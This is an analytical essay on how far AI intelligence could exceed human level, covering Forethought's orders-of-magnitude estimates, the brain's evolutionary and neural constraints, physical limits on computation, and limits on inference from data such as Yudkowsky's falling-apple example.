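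## The view that any ceiling lies far above us

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argue that AI could greatly speed up its own development, accept that a ceiling must exist, because a fixed stock of hardware can run only finitely many algorithms. That number can still be enormous, since one gigabyte of memory can hold 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> different strings of bits, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. Eth and Davidson suspect that the limit is far above us, because humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest that could exist.

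### What held the brain back

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is the classic statement of this view. He argues that people are clearly badly designed for much of the thinking they do. Most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they play chess with visual abilities that evolved for spotting tigers. He doubts that the brain's algorithms are any closer to the best possible software than neurons are to the best possible hardware. He also knows of no reason why improving a mind would suddenly become much harder just above the human level.

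Brains evolved under constraints that a machine doesn't have to share. Natural selection can't plan ahead or start again. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy, so extra neurons have to bring more benefit than the same energy would bring in, say, the immune system. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the usual size, even if such a head would make its owner superintelligent.

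Neurons are also slow. A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, while a processor performs billions of steps per second. A calculation with a billion steps that must run one after another takes a processor about a second and would take neurons more than eleven days. Davidson and Houlden add that a connection between neurons can adjust only to what happens near it, whereas the usual training method for AI adjusts each part of a network according to that part's effect on the final answer.

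Machines have constraints too, though. Chips lose time fetching data from memory, for example. Programmers also mostly have to work with existing chips, whereas evolution developed the brain's hardware and algorithms together.

The evolution of the human brain gives the argument some support. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, better algorithms would have let the brain do the same work with fewer neurons, and the brain would have shrunk to save energy. It grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. This also counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

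The more recent evidence is less favourable. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people have unusually large heads even though their mothers survived giving birth to them. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in the recent past. This could mean that larger brains had stopped adding much intelligence. It could also mean only that more intelligence had stopped leading to more children; the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of an exceptionally clever person, had one child.

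Von Neumann also shows how widely people differ. He did far more than twice as much science as an average person, though his brain was apparently less than twice as large. Davidson and Houlden guess that combining the best human mutations, and adding more like them, could raise intelligence by over 100 IQ points.

A sceptic could reply that the leap from chimpanzees to humans was a one-time gain. Once a species can talk and pass on what it knows, a cleverer brain may add much less. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only just past this threshold, because they can't copy skills directly between brains the way programs could copy theirs. But he also considers the possibility that the first 1% of the ability to share knowledge was worth more than the other 99%.

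He is less impressed by the argument that humans can already think about anything thinkable because they can follow any set of instructions. An immortal person who couldn't understand linear algebra could simulate von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand the subject.

So it seems likely that minds much better than ours are possible. It is harder to say how much better, but Forethought tried to quantify this in March 2025.

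### Twelve orders of magnitude from software

The estimate begins with how much computation a person uses to learn. If the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second, thirty years of life (about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds) come to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Forethought compared this with a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10<sup>29</sup> operations. It assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, so the figure is not an estimate for the GPT-6 Astra that came out in 2026. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, humans would be learning with 100,000 times less computation, and software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's efficiency.

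Human learning could itself be more efficient. Davidson and Houlden list seven possible improvements and guess how large each might be:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learner's time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
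| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| More of what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of thoughts instead of language | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the widest range. DeepMind found in 2022 that a language model makes the best use of its training computation when it learns from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections. If it takes in one piece of data per second for thirty years, it gets only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces, roughly two million times too few by this rule. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a smaller network with more data could reach the same performance with roughly 30,000 times less computation. But the rule comes from language models, and the brain may follow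 a different one. It is also unclear what should count as one piece of data, since the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high guesses gives about 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought that 14 seemed extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they reduced it to 10, leaving a range of 4 to 10. Adding the 5 orders of magnitude between GPT-6 and the brain gives 9 to 15, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12. Without the reduction, the midpoint would have been 14, making the estimate a hundred times larger.

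### Chips and energy

Forethought then adds the possible gains from more energy-efficient chips. Today's chips do about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information, would allow roughly 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> if each operation erases about ten bits. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude more, which Forethought rounds to 6. Only about 2 of these seem possible with the present kind of chip, but reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond all 6.

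The remaining gain comes from making more chips and powering them. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the power available to AI chips by 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing everything the sun emits would add another 9, for a total of 14.

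The full estimate is therefore 12 + 6 + 5 = 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth, or 12 + 6 + 14 = 32 with the sun's whole output. Rounding alone can shift the smaller total by an order of magnitude, since using 6.5 for chips and 5.5 for production on Earth would make it 24.

Much of this total has little to do with how fast a single mind can infer. More chips allow larger models or more copies, and more efficient chips allow more operations per joule. Only the 12 orders of magnitude from software concern how much a mind can get out of each operation.

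### Redoing the sum

If a laboratory in 2026 trained a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>29</sup>, and those operations were as useful as the brain's, the gap between its training and human learning would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The range for software would fall to 7–13, with a midpoint of 10, and the full totals would fall to 21 and 30.

This changes the starting point, so the laboratory would have less far to go, but the ceiling would still be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above human learning. If the model were less capable than a person, the gap would also be larger than 3, because reaching human level with the same methods would take more computation.

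Davidson and Houlden made a similar change in August 2025. They assumed 10<sup>28</sup> operations for the first AI able to do all AI research, allowed for uncertainty about the brain, and arrived at a gap of 2 to 6. Their range for software is therefore 6 to 16, with a midpoint of 11.

Most of the table is guesswork, especially the inputs for software. The brain's 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is a rough estimate, the training figures are projections, and the claim that a chip's operations are as useful as the brain's is a simplifying assumption. The figures for the efficiency of today's chips and the electricity that data centres use are at least based on measurements, and Landauer's limit comes from physics. Forethought calls its estimate a rough research note and warns that it is less confident than usual in the methods. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope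 calculation and say that the distance to the limit is an especially large uncertainty in it.

The range applies only to what a fixed amount of computation could achieve. Davidson and Houlden mean that a training run of fixed size could produce a mind so capable that human-style learning would need up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as much computation to match it. They think the possible savings at a fixed level of ability could be much smaller. They don't claim that software could match a human expert with 10<sup>10</sup> times less computation than a human lifetime, which would let a program learn everything the expert knows in 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or about a tenth of a second of brain activity.

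Even the low end of their range would be far outside past experience. The largest improvement they cite is that training a model as good as GPT-2 became a hundred times more efficient over three years.

### What a trillion times more effective compute would buy

A system trained with ten times the effective compute may be only a little better at any particular task. Increasing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion times, would not produce a mind that infers a trillion times faster.

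Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Applied to 30,000 AI researchers who match top human experts and think at 30 times human speed, this would give 30 million researchers thinking at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between each of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one.

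So a millionfold increase in effective compute would make an individual mind only four times faster. If a second millionfold increase had the same effect, the full trillionfold increase would make each mind 16 times faster. The extra copies would help most with work that divides into separate parts, and much less with work that requires a long chain of steps. The quality of each mind's thinking would also improve, which could matter more than speed, but nobody has a good unit for measuring it.

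Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare possible gains in effective compute with the progress between past models. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about one jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that pattern continued, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude would produce four such jumps, 23 between seven and eight, and 32 between ten and eleven. None of these gains would supply missing evidence, but even four such jumps beyond human experts would be a huge change, though one easier to imagine than a trillionfold increase in intelligence.

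### Are the numbers too precise?

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* asked why fundamentally better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million times. Known physical limits barely restrict the answer. The commenter worried that the amount of mathematics in the paper would lead readers to think its estimate of the limit rested on good evidence.

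Davidson replied that the reader had found the least grounded part of the estimate, the part meant to cover every improvement not listed elsewhere. He had asked various people how far learning could improve on the brain and had other people review their guesses. He agreed that his range was probably too narrow and added warnings about guesswork to the paper. But he thought the guesses still contained some information, because the people he interviewed suggested several large improvements on the brain when they might have suggested none.

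The reader's objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12, but it doesn't suggest that the ceiling is closer to us. A range that is too narrow could be wrong at either end, and the reader's examples were all higher than Davidson's.

Another commenter pointed out that the paper counts data as part of software. Much recent progress came from training on text already on the internet, and automated researchers couldn't find another supply that large. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He noted that internet text is poorly suited to teaching many practical tasks, so AI systems might create better material themselves. This matters for the estimate because better teaching material alone accounts for a factor of up to 300 in the table.

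### The case for a ceiling near human level

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, predicts that AI will improve but level off within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. At most, it could become something like a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. The writer argues that chips are approaching physical limits, that most of the best training data is already in use, and that new knowledge requires slow experiments. Large improvements in algorithms might also run out, as they did in sorting. Quicksort (1959) was a big advance on bubble sort (1956), but later methods have improved on it only slightly.

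The writer admits that the argument about algorithms is the weakest. Sorting is a narrow problem, and for methods that compare items two at a time, mathematicians can prove the minimum number of comparisons needed. Nobody has a comparable proof for learning. The arguments about data and experiments are stronger, but they concern how quickly an AI could gain new knowledge from the world, so they don't show that human brains already use their evidence well.

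One commenter replied that people learn from far fewer examples than language models do, which shows that better learning algorithms exist. The commenter also mentioned slow neurons, the birth canal and biases in human reasoning, and expected progress to level off far above human level.

The writer answered, much as OMN would, that evolution may have done much of the learning in advance. This is also a problem for Forethought's estimate, because the 10<sup>24</sup> operations cover one human lifetime and leave out everything evolution did beforehand. If a developer had to repeat that work, reaching human efficiency could take far more operations than the estimate suggests. But that efficiency would still be possible, since people have it, so the objection does not imply a lower ceiling.

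Progress can also slow long before it reaches the ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's own model. The pace depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research and this number is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. Their median guess is that the number starts at 1.2. They assume it falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after about 2 of the 11 orders of magnitude. Erdil and Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that the acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude.

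Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the steady decline is an assumption. Returns could fall much earlier if large improvements need experiments that nobody has the computing power to run, or returns could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

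## What physics allows, and how close brains and chips come

Any mind must run on a physical machine, so the limits on physical machines also apply to minds. Forethought used one of these limits, the minimum energy for erasing information, in its estimate for chips. Physicists have also worked out limits on how quickly a machine can change state and how quickly its parts can communicate.

### How fast matter can change

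A computer has to move from one state to another that can be reliably told apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a minimum amount of time, which depends on the system's energy. If the average energy is *E*, measured from the lowest energy the system can have, it can make at most

4*E*/*h*

distinguishable changes per second, where *h* is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds.

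A quantum state is usually a combination of parts with different energies, and each part turns like the hand of a clock, faster if its energy is higher. For an average energy *E*, the quickest change uses equal parts with energies of 0 and 2*E*. The first part stays still while the second makes 2*E*/*h* turns per second. After half a turn, which takes *h*/4*E* seconds, the state is completely distinguishable from the original. Another half turn restores the original state, so this system only flips between two states. A machine that goes through a long sequence of different states can change at most half as fast, or about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> times per second for each joule.

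The machine only has to contain this energy, not use it up.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which would allow 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the sun gives off. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored about one bit.

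The brain does perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a chip that draws a kilowatt does about 10<sup>16</sup>. Both are at least 24 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, mostly because nearly all the energy in a brain or a chip is in the mass of its atoms and isn't used for computing. Quantum computers reach the Margolus–Levitin rate if we count only the energy of the interactions that carry out their operations, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025).

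Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar ceiling in 1962, about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of a computer's mass. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics. His figure is still within a factor of three of Lloyd's.

Lloyd's argument also has a gap, because it treats each operation as a change to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum machine that can carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three such states. It does this by spreading its progress over many steps at once instead of being at one definite step. This is roughly like a long train, which passes thousands of railway sleepers while travelling the one train length needed to clear the track where it stood. The Margolus–Levitin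 bound limits how quickly the machine can reach a fully distinguishable state, which is like the train moving its full length, but each of Jordan's operations is more like passing a single sleeper.

So energy alone doesn't limit the number of operations, though Jordan thinks it unlikely that our universe allows unlimited speed. It is an open question whether his machine could tolerate noise, or whether any version could run at unlimited speed without unlimited forces between its parts. Jordan points out, as does the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), that the speed of signals and how densely parts can be packed together give a limit. Two neighbouring parts can't complete a joint operation before a signal has passed between them. Light takes about 7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds to travel between atoms 0.2 nanometres apart. If each atom in a kilogram could take part in one operation in that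 time, the total would be about 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second. That is a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, so the objection doesn't lower the limit.

Gravity adds a limit that depends on size. More mass means more energy and so more speed, but too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. A one-litre sphere could hold about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> kilograms (about seven times the mass of the Earth) before collapsing, which would allow about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> operations per second. The maximum mass grows in proportion to the radius, so a sphere with a thousand times the volume could be at most ten times as fast.

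In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, Gambini, Porto and Pullin argue that the limits are tighter than Lloyd's because no real clock keeps perfect time. Their ceiling is three orders of magnitude lower than his for parallel operations and nine orders lower for sequential ones. That would still allow more than 10<sup>41</sup> sequential steps per second.

In principle, relativity offers a partial way around these limits. Time passes more slowly near a black hole, so a person could wait there while a computer far away worked for much longer than the person experienced. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, examined such schemes and found that other physical effects prevent an unlimited gain. If the person and the computer can withstand energies up to *E*, the speed-up can grow by at most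 a factor of roughly 2.7 in each period of *h*/2π*E*. This limit is very loose. At one electronvolt, an energy typical of chemistry, the period is less than 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds, so enormous speed-ups would remain possible if anyone could build such a system.

### Heat

Chips are much closer to the limit on energy use that Rolf Landauer found in 1961. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least

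*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule could pay for about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

The reason is that the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about whether it was 0 or 1 has to go somewhere. If it goes into another part of the memory, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, nobody can recover it, and the surroundings get warmer.

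Ordinary computing erases information constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. When it gives 0, the output doesn't show which of the three other input pairs produced it.

Forethought estimates that today's chips get about 10<sup>13</sup> operations from each joule and could become about three million times more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. That gap is tiny compared with the gap between a chip's speed and Lloyd's limit on speed.

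The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it does 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per joule, about five times as many as a chip. But the brain's efficiency depends heavily on what we count. Zheng and Meister report that neurons transmit about two bits per spike, the electrical pulse that one neuron sends to others. If 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each fire three times per second, they transmit 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second, using about 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> joules per bit, which is about ten billion times Landauer's minimum.

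Some other processes in living things may be much more efficient. *Life's Energy and Information* cites estimates that cells come fairly close to the Landauer limit when they build proteins, but warns that such estimates depend on what counts as processing a bit.

A computer could avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations like this can carry out any computation. The computer accumulates leftover bits, but it can copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns those bits to their starting values without erasing anything. This needs extra memory and roughly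 twice as many steps.

Lloyd compares the energy for each operation to energy borrowed from a battery and returned afterwards. Engineers have built electronic circuits on this principle that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. Correcting errors still produces heat, because the computer has to erase the information about what went wrong. But if one operation in a trillion went wrong, the computer would need only about one erasure per trillion operations. Landauer's limit is therefore a serious constraint on computers as we build them now, but it doesn't mean that every inference must waste a fixed amount of energy.

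### Distance

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A processor that takes three billion steps per second can therefore send a signal at most 10 centimetres in one step. If it requests a result from a processor 300 metres away, the signal takes at least a microsecond, or 3,000 steps, each way.

Lloyd measures how parallel a machine has to be by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time one bit takes to flip. The table applies the same measure to other machines, counting one spike as a step for the brain.

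| Machine | Time to cross it | Time per step | Steps per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 3 cm wide | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.33 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Brain, 15 cm long | 1.5 to 150 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 1.5 to 150 |
| Data centre, 300 m across | 1 microsecond | 0.33 nanoseconds | 3,000 |
| Computer the size of the Earth | 42 milliseconds | 0.33 nanoseconds | 130 million |
| Lloyd's one-litre computer | 0.33 nanoseconds | 4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds | 10 billion |

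When the last number is large, each part of the machine has to do most of its work without hearing from distant parts. This is fine if the work divides into separate pieces, but making the parts faster hardly helps if every step needs results from the whole machine. (How far reasoning can be divided in this way depends on the problem.)

Parallel operation doesn't raise Lloyd's maximum number of operations per second, which is the same whether the energy goes into a few very fast gates or many slow ones. For a long chain of steps, the best design is a small computer with few bits. At the extreme, Lloyd imagines compressing his kilogram into a black hole, where a signal could travel around it in less time than a bit takes to flip. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute, and this one would evaporate in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds.

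Distance also limits how large a mind can be if it has to think as a single unit. A signal could make half a million round trips per second across the data centre, but only about 33 across a brain, at a middling nerve speed of 10 metres per second. A mind that filled the data centre could therefore coordinate its parts about 15,000 times as fast as a human brain does. A mind the size of the Earth would get only about 12 round trips per second, so it would coordinate its parts more slowly than a brain, however fast its chips were.

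### Questions that no device can answer correctly

The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew the present state of the universe perfectly and could predict its whole future. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that no such mind could exist inside the universe it was predicting, even if it had unlimited speed and energy.

Wolpert starts with the set of all histories the universe could have. He defines an inference device as anything inside the universe that has a setup and reaches a yes-or-no conclusion. The setup includes the question and any data or program. The device can infer a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, if each question of the form "will it be 20 degrees?" has a setup that leads the device to the correct answer in every possible history containing that setup. This definition covers measurement and memory as well as prediction.

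For every device, there is some quantity that it can't infer. Suppose a computer has to answer the question "Will your red light be on at noon?" by turning on a green light for yes or a red light for no at noon. If the green light comes on, the correct answer is no, and if the red light comes on, the correct answer is yes, so the computer is wrong either way. Wolpert's example asks about the state of the universe at another time, but in a deterministic universe that state also reveals which light was on.

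The result is the same whether the computer has a second or a million years to think before noon. Even if somebody put the correct answer in its program, the computer couldn't give that answer without making it false. The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light. Wolpert compares it to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

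But a child looking at the lights could answer the question easily. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. These questions are impossible for a particular device, however fast it is, because its own answer affects whether the answer is correct. That limits what a device can know, but not how quickly it can infer everything else.

### The limits of neurons

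Nerve signals travel along fibres called axons, where tiny pores open and let charged atoms through. The cell then has to use energy to pump the atoms back. In an uninsulated axon, speed increases only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, with sixteen times the volume. The fastest insulated axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and the thinnest uninsulated ones at about 1 metre per second.

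Thinner axons would save space and energy but be noisier. Below a diameter of about a tenth of a micrometre, a single pore that opens at random can set off a false signal. Some axons in the brain are already close to this size, so they probably couldn't have evolved to be much thinner. The wires and optical fibres in a machine don't have this problem because they don't use pores. They can carry signals at more than half the speed of light, over a million times faster than the fastest axon.

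These limits explain why the brain is slower than a chip, but not the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for human behaviour.

The figure counts only differences that matter to the task, so a typist who presses the same key a millisecond later adds nothing. Slow typing doesn't seem to explain why the figure is low, because people who only have to look and remember take in information at similar rates. One memory champion studied 1,467 binary digits for five minutes and recalled them correctly, which is about 5 bits per second. Another memorized the order of a deck of cards in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

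A single neuron in the cortex can also transmit about 10 bits per second, although the brain has around a hundred billion neurons. Zheng and Meister don't think noise or duplication among neurons explains this. A single neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can, and the brain seems to have few groups of neurons that all do the same thing.

Zheng and Meister suspect the cause is that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. The brain seems to have more than enough neurons to do this. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only 2,000, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first brains evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one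 place, so those brains had no use for several trains of thought. But they admit that nobody has found what in the brain's wiring limits people to one at a time.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the figure leaves out the unconscious control of movement is still a good one. Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious learning, using a well-known experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes and their brains adapted. They calculate that the adaptation required only about two bits of learning, because the kittens saw only about a quarter of the usual range of angles. This is a reasonable argument about how much the brain absorbs from its surroundings over a lifetime, but it doesn't show how much information the brain uses to keep a runner upright on rough ground.

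The figure also doesn't measure how much a person thinks. Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves and spends ten minutes choosing one. Her choice carries at most five bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second, yet she may have examined dozens of positions. Similarly, the digits that complete a sudoku add no information to the puzzle, however hard they were to deduce. So the 10 bits per second limit how quickly people take in or express information that matters to a task, not how much reasoning they can do in between.

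Computer programs don't have this limit. When people play programs at the video game StarCraft, organizers have to slow the programs to a rate of actions that people can manage. The limit seems to come from how the human brain is organized, since a brain with the same neurons but several independent trains of thought might also do better than ours.

### Physical theories of intelligence

Some researchers have tried to derive intelligence from physics. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines it as the useful work a system does toward a goal per unit of information it irreversibly processes. If two robots each do 1,000 joules of useful work, but one irreversibly processes a tenth as much information as the other, it is ten times as intelligent by this definition.

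Fagan derives a version of Landauer's limit that covers energy and other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. It applies only to systems that store information in a certain stable way. He also gives a method for separating what an agent causes from what would have happened anyway, so that an agent that only watches a landslide is not counted as causing it. He derives both results from his assumptions, but presents his proposal that gravity emerges from the same limits as a hypothesis.

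But Fagan defines intelligence as this ratio rather than deriving the claim, and someone also has to choose which work counts toward the goal. A switch that opens the gates of a dam could score far higher than a mathematician who spends a year on a proof, because the switch might discard one bit and release an enormous amount of work. The ratio also doesn't include time, so a system could score very well while thinking very slowly. It has no obvious maximum either, since reversible computing could keep reducing how much information a system discards.

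*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* proposes measuring how hard a problem is by the smallest product of energy and time with which any physical process could solve it. Since quantum computers can work at the Margolus–Levitin rate, this product is proportional to the number of steps the problem requires. A problem that takes 10<sup>30</sup> steps, for example, would need at least a sixth of a millisecond on a machine with one joule available for computing, or a sixth of a second with a thousandth of a joule. Physics determines how steps convert to time and energy, but the number of steps depends on the problem and the best method for solving it.

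## How much can be concluded from given observations

A mind can't reliably conclude more than its observations and prior knowledge support, however fast its hardware. To pick out the true one of *N* equally likely hypotheses every time, it needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information, just as the questioner with 1,024 candidates needed ten yes-or-no answers. For a trillion hypotheses, that is about 40 bits. With only 30 bits, even a perfect reasoner would find the right one at most about once in a thousand attempts.

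Prior knowledge helps by reducing *N*, the number of possibilities. A detective who could suspect anyone on Earth needs about 33 bits of information to identify a murderer, but only three if she already knows that the murderer was one of eight dinner guests.

A megabyte of video contains 8 million bits, but most of them may have nothing to do with the question. Yudkowsky accepts this in *That Alien Message*, the 2008 short story in which he made his claim about the falling apple. He writes that repeated bits add nothing and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. In a 2023 critique of the claim, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on. Its picture is hardly more informative than one from a Game Boy camera.

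Even data that bears on a question can carry very little information about it. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin 100 times, then flips a weighted coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads so far. The record of the first 100 flips is 100 bits long, but it carries only about 0.007 bits about the last flip, because the share of heads is nearly always close to a half. The best predictor would be right about 54% of the time.

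### The falling apple

In Yudkowsky's story, stars across the galaxy start to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit per second. After seven weeks they have sent a picture of about 4 million bits, and the next picture arrives ten years later. The humans in the story have an average IQ of 140 and spend the decade on analysis. They theorize that the first picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The second supports this theory and lets them guess at laws of motion, and they revise those laws after the third. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky argues that a very fast mind watching a webcam could likewise put years of thought into each frame.

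He then claims that a superintelligence would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third video frame of a falling apple. He allows that it might favour Newton's theory, with general relativity "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

The frames could not show whether Newton's theory or relativity is right. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of roughly *GM*/*Rc*<sup>2</sup>, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. That fraction is 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or a little under one part in a billion. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third, so the two predictions would differ by about 0.015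 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom. If the picture is a metre wide and 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers a millimetre, about 65 million times that difference.

Averaging measurements would improve precision, but only with the square root of their number, so it would take about four quadrillion of them. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the difference would look like a tiny change in the strength of gravity, and a mind that had only seen an apple wouldn't know what strength to expect.

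The three frames therefore barely change the odds between the two theories. A mind that favoured Newton's theory by a million to one because it is simpler would still favour it by about a million to one after seeing the frames. They can make both theories more likely only by ruling out others, such as a theory in which apples hover.

This is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote, but it makes the claim rather weak, because a mind that considers every possible theory has general relativity on its list before it sees the first frame. The claim is only interesting if the theory ranks high enough to be worth testing.

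Titotal argues against a stronger reading, in which the superintelligence rates Newtonian gravity as highly probable after three frames and general relativity as fairly probable after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. Titotal accepts that a mind could learn a lot from the first few frames. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, it might infer that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object, and from a third it might suspect that the apple is accelerating. But the gains shrink quickly, and the 21st frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first 20.

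In Newton's theory, masses also attract each other, but a webcam can't detect this between apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about one nanometre in ten seconds. (The essay gives a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, but he needed a lead ball of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

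Many other theories fit the frames just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Titotal shows the reader pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity. Physicists chose Einstein's theory over Newton's based on the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse and an error of about a hundredth of a degree per century in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

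The essay is less convincing when it argues that Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, would count against an unseen Earth some 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than the apple. A rule that favours short descriptions penalizes complicated theories, not heavy objects, and 10<sup>25</sup> is a short number to write down.

Readers on LessWrong who defended Yudkowsky mostly appealed to simplicity too. One guessed that a program for general relativity would be under a kilobyte, while a few images can contain megabytes. This doesn't answer the objection, because programs for Newtonian gravity or for a constant downward force would also be short, and the extra megabytes don't help choose between them. A better defence starts from the fact that Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. By thinking about the theories rather than measuring the apple, a mind that found this suspicious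 might look for a theory in which influences travel at a limited speed, and so arrive at general relativity as something worth testing.

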